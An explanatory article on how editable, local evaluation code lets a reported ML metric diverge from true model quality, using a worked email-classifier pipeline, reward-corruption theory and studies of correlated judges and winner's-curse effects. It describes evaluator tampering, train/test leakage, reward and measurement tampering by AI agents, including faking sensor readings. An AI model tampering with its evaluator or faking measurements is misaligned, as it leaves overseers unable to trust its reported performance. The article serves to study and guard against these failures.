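# Measurement channels in machine learning pipelines: how one editable score mixes model quality with reporting quality

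## What is a measurement channel in a machine learning pipeline?

Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program is called a model, and the fitting is called training. A pipeline is the chain of scripts and files that runs from raw data, through training, to a statement of how well the model works, usually a number. The measurement channel is everything between the trained model and the number people read: the test data, the model's predictions, the scoring code, the settings, the logs and the final report. These are ordinary files, and editing almost any of them can change the number without changing the model.

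### One pipeline, from the data to the table

Suppose a company wants to send each customer email to the right one of ten departments. It has 10,000 old emails, each labeled with the department that eventually dealt with it. An engineer shuffles them and sets aside 8,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. The last 1,000 are called held-out data because they are kept out of training and tuning. This is necessary because, as *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, explains, a model that only repeated the labels it had already seen would score perfectly on those emails but be useless on new ones.

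Tuning needs its own rows for a similar reason. Anyone who tries twenty settings and keeps the best has fitted the settings to the data used to compare them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine governments and the European Union), lists tuning on the final test set among the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to draw out a model's best performance.

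Next, a script called `train_model.py` fits a small language model to the 8,000 training rows. Another script runs the model on the test emails and writes a thousand predictions to a file. Then `evaluate.py` runs. It is the evaluator, the code that computes and reports the metric. It reads the predictions and the true labels, counts the matches and divides by the number of rows. It prints "accuracy: 0.80", writes the same figure to a metrics file and adds a line to a log. A week later somebody copies 0.80 into a table in a report for the managers, and this copying is also part of the channel.

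Bigger projects often replace the home-made scripts with an evaluation harness, a reusable program that prompts or runs models, extracts their answers and scores them. The International Network recommends shared harnesses because they reduce one-off coding errors, though a bug in one reaches everybody who uses it. With or without a harness, the files usually sit together in a workspace, a folder of code and data that both engineers and AI agents can read and edit. An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and changes files in a loop until it judges the task done.

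Accuracy is a scalar metric: a single number that summarises an evaluation. To see what can go wrong with it, some notation helps. Model quality, Q, is how well the model truly performs on the kind of data it exists to handle, which here means the share of next year's emails it would route correctly. Nobody observes Q directly. The reported metric, R, is the number the pipeline emits. Part of the gap between them is luck, because a different thousand emails would have given a slightly different count. The systematic part is the reporting error, B:

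R = Q + B + chance

Reporting quality is high when B is near zero. With 1,000 test rows and an accuracy of about 0.80, the chance term has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 0.013, so a change of one percentage point in either direction could easily be due to chance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader set of similar questions. Q is generalized accuracy, as long as the questions resemble the model's real work.

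B can be negative. Suppose the model writes "Billing." with a full stop in 50 of its correct answers, and the evaluator accepts only an exact match with "Billing". R drops to 0.75, although the model is no worse. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found exact matching in 81.3 percent of them.

### Five ways to raise 0.80

The more tempting errors go upwards. Suppose the model is right on 800 of the 1,000 test rows and that Q is also 0.80.

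Some of the model's wrong answers are rambling, such as "this could be refunds or billing," and don't match any department. The evaluator originally counted these as wrong. Then someone adds a line that skips any row the evaluator can't parse. This removes 100 of the 200 wrong answers from the count, so accuracy rises from 800/1,000 to 800/900. An engineer could make this edit in good faith while fixing a crash.

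The score can also change because the evaluator reads a different file. Suppose the model gets 630 of the 700 short test emails right but only 170 of the 300 long ones. Scoring only the short emails gives 0.90 instead of 0.80. Someone can also loosen the metric, so that a row counts as correct when the true department is among the model's two best guesses. This happens for 930 of the 1,000 emails, and the resulting 0.93 is a valid score if it is labeled "top-two accuracy" rather than "accuracy". The crudest change is to delete the calculation and have the script print 0.97.

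| What changed | Calculation | R | Q | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 / 1,000 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Evaluator skips 100 unparseable wrong answers | 800 / 900 | 0.889 | 0.80 | +0.089 |
| Evaluator scores short emails only | 630 / 700 | 0.900 | 0.80 | +0.100 |
| Second guesses count | 930 / 1,000 | 0.930 | 0.80 | +0.130 |
| Script prints a constant | none | 0.970 | 0.80 | +0.170 |
| Test labels leak into training | 950 / 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.80 | +0.150 |

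The printed constant is the plainest case of evaluator tampering, which means changing the evaluator so that the reported metric no longer reflects the model's performance. The term comes from *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), a test of AI agents that do machine learning engineering. The definition doesn't mention motive, so it also covers the good-faith edit that skips awkward rows. That seems right when the aim is to interpret a reported number, because 0.889 misleads the managers just as much whatever the engineer intended.

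The solution to these edits is a reference metric, which is the same metric recomputed by code that the party being scored cannot change. For example, evaluating the same model on another machine with a clean copy of `evaluate.py` and the test labels gives 0.80 each time.

The table's last row is train/test leakage, the use of held-out examples or their labels while building the model. Suppose the test emails slip into the training file, and the model memorises the answers to 150 of the 200 it used to get wrong. The evaluator is unmodified and correctly counts 950 right answers. This time the model has changed, but the improvement won't carry over to next year's emails, because the model has learnt which department handled 150 particular old ones. A clean copy of the evaluator would also print 0.95. A reference metric run on the same test rows therefore can't detect leakage, though it exposes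 every other trick in the table. Atinafu and Cohen look for leakage by logging which files the training script opens.

### What "scalar", "local" and "editable" each add

A score such as 0.889 does not show how it was calculated, including that the denominator was 900. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object to reporting an evaluation as only a model, a benchmark and a score. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of tests built from mathematics problems. The figure is the model's accuracy on the advanced maths split of one benchmark in that family. When they ran their tracing tool over roughly 102,000 published results, 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. The International Network accordingly tells evaluators to keep the full logs, the scoring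 settings and the exact code version identifier alongside any summary figure.

"Local" means that the evaluator runs where the training runs, usually on the same machine and under the same person's control, and no second party has computed the score. This is normal even for published scores: Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures diverged by more than the tool's 5 percent threshold in about half the cases. Different set-ups could explain much of that divergence, so it doesn't measure dishonesty, but it suggests that a score from a single party may depend considerably on how that party ran the test. By contrast, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) describes a programme in which NIST supplies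 the data, metrics and scoring, and withholds the test sets from developers.

An evaluator is editable if the person or agent whose work it scores can change the scoring code. This doesn't depend on where it runs, since an evaluator on the engineer's own machine can be in a read-only folder, and one in a distant data centre is editable if the team holds the password. Atinafu and Cohen point out that in machine learning engineering the evaluator is often a script in the same workspace that the agent has permission to rewrite. Somebody has to be able to fix bugs in the evaluator, but the permission that lets an engineer correct the full-stop problem also lets the same engineer skip the awkward rows.

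Removing any one of the three properties helps but never solves the problem completely. If the pipeline published all thousand predictions next to the labels, a reader could recount them. If an outsider ran the evaluation, the company's edits to its own copy would not matter. Making the evaluator read-only would prevent new edits but wouldn't fix existing bugs or leaked labels.

### A sound channel can carry a poor metric

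A measurement channel has integrity if the evaluation ran as intended, on the intended data, and its result reached the reader unaltered. All five tricks in the table break channel integrity. Leakage breaks it because the intended data were emails the model had never seen. Channel integrity is separate from validity, which is whether the metric, correctly computed, measures what people care about.

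A measurement channel can be sound even when the metric is poor. Suppose that at a second company, 800 of every 1,000 emails concern billing. A program that always answers "billing" scores 0.80. The test rows, the arithmetic and the table in the report are all correct, but nine departments never receive an email. Bean and colleagues give a subtler example. AIME is an American mathematics competition that candidates sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score may be an accurate count of correct answers and still fail to predict how well the model handles bigger numbers. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it stands for, and only 53.4 percent of the articles in their review offered any evidence of it.

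*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The models had learnt to recognise scans from hospitals with higher pneumonia rates, and did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Even if the evaluation code were bug-free, a score from familiar hospitals could mislead doctors elsewhere about how well the model would work for them.

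The reverse can also happen. The first company could replace plain accuracy with a better metric, one that weights each misrouted email by the staff hours needed to correct it, and check the weights with the people who do that work. But if a file path in `evaluate.py` still points to last month's predictions, the company will be using an excellent metric to score a model it no longer uses.

NIST guidance published in late 2025 asks for both properties: scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming or subversion. The vocabulary is not settled, however. NIST classifies cheating by AI models under "external validity", the question of whether results generalise beyond the test, while under the definitions above it is a failure of integrity. The narrower usage is more practical because the two kinds of failure need very different repairs. For example, locking `evaluate.py`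 would not help the nine neglected departments, and a file path can't be corrected by refining the metric.

### Where the phrase comes from

Atinafu and Cohen write that success in many machine learning workflows depends on a measurement channel, "often a single scalar metric emitted by local evaluation code". They cite a 2015 paper on "hidden technical debt", the maintenance work that builds up unnoticed in machine learning systems. Their description emphasizes the metric, but they list scripts, data splits and outputs as editable, and the wider sense of the term covers these too.

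They also compare it to the older idea of a "reward channel" in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward from the reward the agent observes, with a corruption function that turns the true reward into the observed one. The paper then proves how little an agent can learn from observed reward without further assumptions. One of its examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and yields the maximum reading. True reward corresponds to Q and observed reward to R. The parallel is loose in one respect, because reward trains the agent directly, whereas an accuracy figure often has its effect through whoever reads it and decides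 what to try next.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In the email pipeline, making the script print a constant would change the function, while giving the unedited script a file of short emails would change the input. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines a related term, measurement tampering, as an AI system manipulating several measurements at once to create the illusion of a good result.

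Two broader ideas underlie these terms. The first is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Reward hacking is the machine learning version of this. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and thereby doing poorly on the true reward. The definition covers failures of validity as well as integrity, since a system can exploit a badly chosen metric without changing the code that computes it.

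*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a simple example of an agent whose reward depends on a quality score for its summaries. The agent can increase its reward either by writing better summaries or by taking control of the scoring.

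## Why can one number not tell a better model from a better-looking report?

A month after reporting 0.80, the email company's pipeline prints 0.85, and the managers want to know whether the model has improved. With e standing for chance, the equation for the reported metric is

R = Q + B + e

If we ignore e for now, R = Q + B, and R = 0.85 could arise in several ways. If the evaluator is sound, Q = 0.85 and B = 0. If someone has edited the evaluator to skip some awkward rows, the model may be no better than last month, with Q = 0.80 and B = 0.05. If the evaluator is rejecting some correct answers, the model may have improved more than the managers think, with Q = 0.90 and B = −0.05. With one equation and two unknowns, every Q between 0 and 1 has a B that fits. Statisticians say that R does not identify Q, meaning that even someone who knew R exactly could not work out Q from it.

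### Why repeating the test doesn't help

People usually respond to a doubtful score by collecting more scores. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging many runs brings the random part, e, close to zero and leaves Q + B.

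*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides e into data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, and prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Running the model ten times on the same thousand emails reduces only prediction noise, while adding emails reduces both. The company could also retrain the model with several random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, to average out luck in training. But all these runs go through the same evaluator, so if it adds 0.05 to each score, the average will also be 0.05 too high.

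More data can make the conclusion worse by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong number. Suppose Q = 0.80 and B = 0.05. With 100 test emails, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is about R ± 0.07 and contains Q about 71 percent of the time. With 1,000 emails, the interval narrows to R ± 0.022 and contains Q less than 1 percent of the time.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Messing had three language models judge the same answers, using five wordings of the instructions. Nominal 95 percent intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage at 100 matches, but at 2,000 matches they contained the target only 78 percent of the time. The target was the average over all three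 judges and five wordings, so the experiment measures the error from relying on one combination but not any mistake that all three judges share.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, works out the limit algebraically for benchmarks that a language model grades. Some of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the systems under test (variance σ_s²), and some comes from particular judges favouring particular systems (variance σ_sj²). With a single judge and an unlimited number of test items, the reliability of the scores approaches

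σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

This ceiling does not depend on the number of items. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, it was 0.798 when Anand used six current models as the pool of judges. That is just under the conventional threshold of 0.8, so adding prompts could not reach the threshold; reaching it took five judges. With the same pool, the ceiling was above 0.8 on three of the four sets of items, and asking judges to compare two answers instead of grading each one raised it to 0.986. But comparison introduced a systematic error: a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The formula is also optimistic in one respect, because it counts a preference shared by every judge as a real difference between systems and includes it in σ_s².

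Repeating a measurement can also fail for a simpler reason. Anand sent his requests through a gateway that stored old responses, and at first 99.8 percent of the repeat judgments were exact copies. Anyone who treated them as new judgments would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

### The formal version: a robot with an unreliable reward

Nothing so far rules out some cleverer way of using the scores. Everitt and colleagues, in the 2017 paper with the showering robot, prove that without further assumptions there isn't one. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward between 0 and 1 for being in each state. They add a corruption function. If T(s) is the true reward in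 state s, the agent observes

O(s) = C_s(T(s))

where C_s is the corruption in that state. In the kitchen, where the sensor works, C_s returns whatever it receives. In the shower it returns 1 regardless. The agent sees only O, but the designers care about T. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than it could have collected had it known the truth.

They prove in their No Free Lunch theorem (Theorem 11) that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy (a rule for choosing actions) has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

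The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Take any T and C, and define

T⁻(s) = 1 − T(s) and C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

In the mirror world everything good is bad and vice versa, but the corruption turns each reward around again before the agent sees it:

C⁻_s(T⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − T(s))) = C_s(T(s))

The observations are therefore the same in both worlds, and the agent behaves the same way in each because a policy can respond only to observations. Each state's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over t steps the agent's two totals add up to t, and a higher total in one world means a lower total in the other.

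Suppose the robot has 100 steps, and its sensor reads 1 when it showers and 0 when it bakes a cake. In one world the sensor is right. In the mirror world, showers are worth 0 and cakes are worth 1. A robot that showers for k steps and bakes for the rest earns k in the first world and 100 − k in the mirror world. The best possible total is 100 in both, so its regrets are 100 − k and k, and the larger is at least 50. The worst policy has a regret of 100. The general proof uses the same calculation. If the best and worst totals over t steps are M and m in one world, the best total in its mirror image is t − m. Any policy's totals in the two worlds add up to t, so its two regrets add up to M + (t − m) − t = M − m, and at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

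In a pipeline, each workspace corresponds to a state, and the corruption function is whatever the measurement channel does to Q before it is reported. The mirror image of a model with an accuracy of 0.85 is a model with an accuracy of 0.15 and an evaluator that counts mistakes as successes and successes as mistakes, so the reported accuracy is 0.85 in both cases.

Everitt and colleagues show that limiting the number of faults isn't enough. They consider an agent that knows the maximum number of corrupt states, can move around freely, and treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best on that evidence. But it would observe the same rewards if this state had the lowest true reward and a state that looked terrible had the highest, which requires only two corrupt states. With 100 states at risk, the agent can lose an average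 of 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. Similarly, if 100 teams each score their own model and only two of the scores are wrong, one of those two may be at the top of the table.

### One safe observer, or more than 2q

The agent learns about each state's reward only while in that state, so nothing elsewhere can contradict the reading it gets in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore turn to what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in one state can learn the reward of another. For instance, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is a good idea.

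Their Theorem 19 gives conditions under which such an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time. The agent must be able to reach every state, and each state's reward must be observable either from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. The agent can trust what it observes from a safe state. Otherwise it can take the majority value, because if at most q of 2q + 1 observations are wrong, at least q + 1 are right and agree with each other.

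The paper's example has two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, and a corrupt state can distort anything the agent observes from there. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 for s₁ while in s₁, and 1 for s₂ while in s₂. A decoupled agent sees both rewards from each state, and observes (0, 1) both times. For each possible pair of true rewards, the table lists which states would have to be corrupt to produce those observations.

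| True rewards (s₁, s₂) | Corrupt states, ordinary agent | Corrupt states, decoupled agent |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | s₂ | both |
| (0, 1) | neither | neither |
| (1, 0) | both | both |
| (1, 1) | s₁ | both |

Both agents can cross out any row that needs two corrupt states. This leaves the ordinary agent with three possibilities and the decoupled agent with only (0, 1), which must be the truth.

The decoupled agent was a little lucky, because it had only two observers and the theorem requires more than two when q = 1. If the reading had been (0, 1) from s₁ and (1, 1) from s₂, the agent would have known that one state was corrupt but not which. With a third observer, it could have identified the corrupt state.

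Scoring a model with an evaluator from outside its workspace helps separate model quality from reporting quality. Suppose a company reports a score of 0.85 for its model, but a trusted outside evaluator gives the same model 0.80 on the same test emails. The company's own evaluator then added the other 0.05. Because of leakage, a safe evaluation requires protecting the data as well as the code.

Without a trusted scorer, the company needs three scorers if at most one can fail, or five if two can. If three scorers return 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85, the company should accept 0.80. But if two of them use the same faulty function to read the model's answers, the three could return 0.85, 0.85 and 0.80, and the vote would pick the wrong number. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because two scorers have failed and the company allowed for only one failure.

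Language models used as scorers often fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of nine is guaranteed to be right only if at most four can be wrong, but all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94 percent.

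Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18, and an unlimited supply of similar judges would be worth about 2.6. The items included many on which people disagree, so some of the judges' "errors" are debatable. Still, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, in which ten judges were worth 3.51 even when they were unanimous.

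*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows how to estimate the accuracy of several classifiers from their predictions alone, provided that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Scripts may come closer to this independence than language models do, but two programmers who misread a vague specification in the same way will write the same bug.

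The limit on failures is even harder to defend if something is trying to fool the scorers. In one dataset from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, short programs may remove a diamond from a simulated vault, and three measurements check whether it is still there: the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed list of the contents. One program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and uses altered code to fake the shine and the list, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

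### What engineers know that the theorem ignores

The obvious objection to the No Free Lunch theorem is that it allows every conceivable corruption, while real evaluators fail in only some of those ways. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the result "not surprising", since the observed reward has no connection to the true one when corruption is unlimited. No engineer seriously expects the mirror-image evaluator, which gets every row backwards, and reading a single row would rule it out.

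The pair that matters in practice is much harder to tell apart. If the extra 0.05 comes from 50 wrongly scored rows in 1,000, an engineer who checks 20 random rows will miss all of them more than a third of the time. The objection holds for the theorem's most extreme worlds, but not for an ordinary case like Q = 0.80 with B = 0.05.

An engineer who knows the size of an evaluator's error can subtract it, as the JCGM's definition of systematic error allows. If only the type of fault is known, the engineer can at least set limits on the true accuracy. Suppose R = 0.85 and the only possible fault is that the evaluator skipped up to 100 of the 1,000 rows. If it skipped 100, it counted 765 correct answers out of 900. The accuracy on all 1,000 rows then lies between 0.765, if every skipped answer was wrong, and 0.865, if every one was right.

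Knowing that the error is constant also helps. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that corruption adds a fixed amount to the feedback in each state. The agent takes one action and asks for a rating of another, which it picks independently. If tampering adds ten points to the rating, it adds them whichever action the agent asked about, so on average the extra points don't teach the agent to favour tampering. In a simulated 3D world, these agents avoided tampering, while standard agents learned to tamper.

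Similarly, in a pipeline, a comparison between two models can be valid even when their absolute scores are wrong. If the same evaluator adds 0.05 to both scores, the difference between them is still the difference in quality, plus chance. This is a good reason to rerun last month's model with this month's evaluator before announcing an improvement. The comparison fails when the error depends on the model. For example, the evaluator that rejected "Billing." because of the full stop penalised only models that used full stops. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption fall outside their assumption.

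Vaguer knowledge helps less, and more data doesn't make it more helpful. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns before seeing the data, can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone cannot. But often the prior only determines how the total, R, is divided between Q and B. Suppose two engineers both expect Q to be near 0.80 and B to be near 0, and use bell curves for their uncertainty. The first gives Q a standard deviation of 0.03 and B a standard deviation of 0.02. After seeing R = 0.85, with negligible chance error, the first engineer estimates Q at 0.835. The second trusts the evaluator less, swaps the two standard deviations, and estimates 0.815. Both are left with a standard deviation of about 0.017, and a million more test emails would not bring their estimates closer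 together. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) describes a similar case from econometrics, in which the range of plausible values never shrinks, however much data arrives.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. People's behaviour depends on both their goals and how well they pursue them, so inferring goals from behaviour again means finding two unknowns from one observation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that a preference for short explanations won't find the right pair. Someone who wants X and plans sensibly behaves just like someone who wants the opposite and always plans to defeat that goal, and the two descriptions are about equally long. Part of the argument is informal, and it depends on the computer language used to measure length. The problem is more basic in a pipeline, because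 "the evaluator has no bug" is the simplest explanation of 0.85 whether or not the evaluator has a bug.

### How far the analogy goes

Everitt and colleagues wrote about agents that act, whereas an evaluation report only describes a model. The central step in their argument still applies to reports because it concerns information. If two situations produce the same observations, no method can distinguish between them.

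*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves similar results about evaluation itself, for a model used in a new setting where nobody has labeled the data. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy there can be identified only if the available data and assumptions about the change determine how the new labels depend on the inputs. No method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change.

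*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) compares two models, much as the No Free Lunch proof compares two worlds. Suppose an evaluator never checks 10 percent of the emails a model will face. Two models could agree on every other email, while one is right on all the unchecked emails and the other is wrong on all of them. Their accuracies differ by 0.10, but the evaluator must give both the same estimate, so that estimate is off by at least 0.05 for at least one of them.

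*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in training. Wherever the evaluator is correct, an AI system that reports its honest beliefs gives the same answers as one that predicts what the evaluator will accept. Training on feedback about behaviour alone therefore can't guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is accurate.

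The analogy is inexact. Uncorrupted observers in Theorem 19 agree exactly, whereas sound evaluations on different test emails will differ by chance, so a vote among them needs some tolerance. Regret is also a worst-case measure. The theorem shows that the score is consistent with a bad model and an evaluator that overrates it, but not how likely that case is. The likelihood depends on how often evaluators contain errors and who can edit them.

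## What goes wrong when people or programs learn from an unsound score?

The email company uses its scores to make decisions, such as which of two models to launch, which parts of the pipeline to keep and which settings to try next. The reported metric mixes model quality with reporting error and chance (R = Q + B + e). The company can still learn something from the metric without channel integrity, because these decisions depend on differences between scores, and a difference can be right even when both scores are wrong.

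### Errors that cancel

An evaluator that adds the same 0.05 to every score still lets the company launch the right model, give or take chance. But the error doesn't even have to be constant. Suppose a clerk mislabeled a random tenth of the test emails, spreading the wrong labels evenly over the other nine departments. A correct answer now earns a point on only nine tenths of the emails, and a wrong answer happens to match the wrong label about one time in nine on the rest:

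R = 0.9Q + 0.1(1 − Q)/9

A model with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.722, and one with 0.90 scores 0.811. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.9, but the better model still scores higher. Ranking models by R gives the correct order, apart from chance, if R rises whenever Q does.

### Errors that don't cancel

The simplest failure is an evaluator that changes between the two runs. Last month's version rejected "Billing." because of the full stop, and this month's version strips punctuation first. The same model scores 0.75 and then 0.80, and the engineer credits the 0.05 gain to whatever else they changed in between.

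An error in the score can also depend on the model being scored. This matters most in an ablation, in which an engineer removes one part of a system and attributes the drop in the score to that part. Suppose the email pipeline includes a lookup table that finds earlier emails from the same customer, and somebody built it from all 10,000 emails, including the test set. For 150 test emails that the model would otherwise get wrong, the table returns the test email itself, with its label. The pipeline scores 0.95 with the table and 0.80 without it, so the team concludes that the table adds 15 points. Both runs use the same evaluator, but only the run with the table has the error. The table may add nothing on next year's emails.

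*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) lists the evaluator as one of eight components of an automated research system, which also include the agents, their tools and their permissions. A gain that a team credits to having several agents may come from another component, such as the evaluator. Ablating one component is therefore informative only if the others, and the errors they cause, stay the same.

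The last problem is that accuracy can't exceed 1, so inflated scores can hide differences between models. If an evaluator adds 0.05 to each score, capped at 1.00, models with true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.99 both score 1.00. Leakage can do the same to much worse models. Two models that have memorised every test label both score 1.00, even if one would route 70 percent of new emails correctly and the other 85 percent.

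### Picking the best of a hundred

Most machine learning projects compare many more than two candidates. In a hyperparameter search, an engineer or a program tries many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers), and keeps the one with the best score.

Suppose there are 100 candidates whose true qualities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Their reporting errors are also normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, and are independent of quality. Nobody is cheating, and the test set is so large that e is negligible.

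Variances of independent quantities add, so the reported scores have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 points. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The best reported score is therefore about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.6 points above the average.

To see how much of this is real, consider all the candidates that might score 5.6 points above average. Some are very good, but more of them are ordinary models with a large error in their favour, because large errors are more common than large differences in quality. For independent normal variables, the average share of the excess that comes from quality is

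var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(B)) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

The search picks its winner on R alone, so the same share applies to the winner. About 1.1 of the 5.6 points come from model quality, and the other 4.5 come from reporting error. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes of error.

| Standard deviation of B | Best R, above average | Part from Q | Part from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
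| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 9.7 |

Even with a bad evaluator, the search improved the company's choice by 1.1 points over a random pick, out of a possible 2.5. However, the reported improvement is about five times the real one, and it grows as the evaluator gets worse. With 1,000 candidates, the best reported score rises to about 7.2 points above average, but the real improvement rises only to 1.4.

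*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the context of business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's true value tends to be lower than its estimate. With three equally good options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected gap is 0.85. The gap shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. A correction to the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives a gap of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of an error in the simulation code.

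Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and shrink it towards what was plausible beforehand. If the average candidate scores 80, the company would shrink a winning score of 85.6 to 81.1. This corrects the reported score, but it doesn't change which candidate wins when all the scores are equally unreliable, because shrinking them all by the same factor leaves them in the same order.

### How large the effect is in practice

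*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the gap in systems that improve themselves. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite task instructions for themselves or for another Qwen model. In each round the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used.

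These errors arise by chance, because a small set of items happens to suit some instructions better than others. They don't average out, because the loop uses the same items in every round. In a study whose plan was fixed in advance, the loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 items and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

The contrast between reported and real gains was starker when the loops started from an instruction that already worked well. Loops with 16 items initially reported gains of 12.5 points on sorting questions by type and 14.1 on sorting bank customers' queries, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts, had the same problem. Restarted from its own best program with 16 items, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

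It is less clear how much the noisy scores harmed the models themselves. On question sorting, using 256 items instead of 16 raised the smaller Qwen model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. Using more items had no detectable benefit on school mathematics problems, and GEPA's real gains didn't grow with the number of items either, even with a larger search budget. A noisy score reliably exaggerates progress, but the search sometimes finds much the same model as it would with a less noisy one.

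### One broken evaluator

The 100-candidate calculation assumes that very large errors are very rare, but software bugs don't follow a normal distribution. Suppose a 101st candidate has a broken evaluator that always prints 100. The other candidates' scores average 80, and the best is typically 85.6. The new candidate always wins, but its score is unrelated to its quality, so its expected quality is only average. The broken evaluator therefore eliminates the 1.1 points of real quality that the search had gained over picking a model at random.

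Shrinking the scores doesn't help, because the earlier factor of 0.2 turns 100 into 84, which is still higher than 81.1. That factor is wrong for this candidate, but only someone who already suspected the candidate's evaluator would know that.

An engineer would probably investigate a perfect score, so a fault that produces a believable score is more dangerous. If the broken evaluator always printed 87, it would still beat all 100 others about 92 percent of the time, and 87 is a plausible result for a good model.

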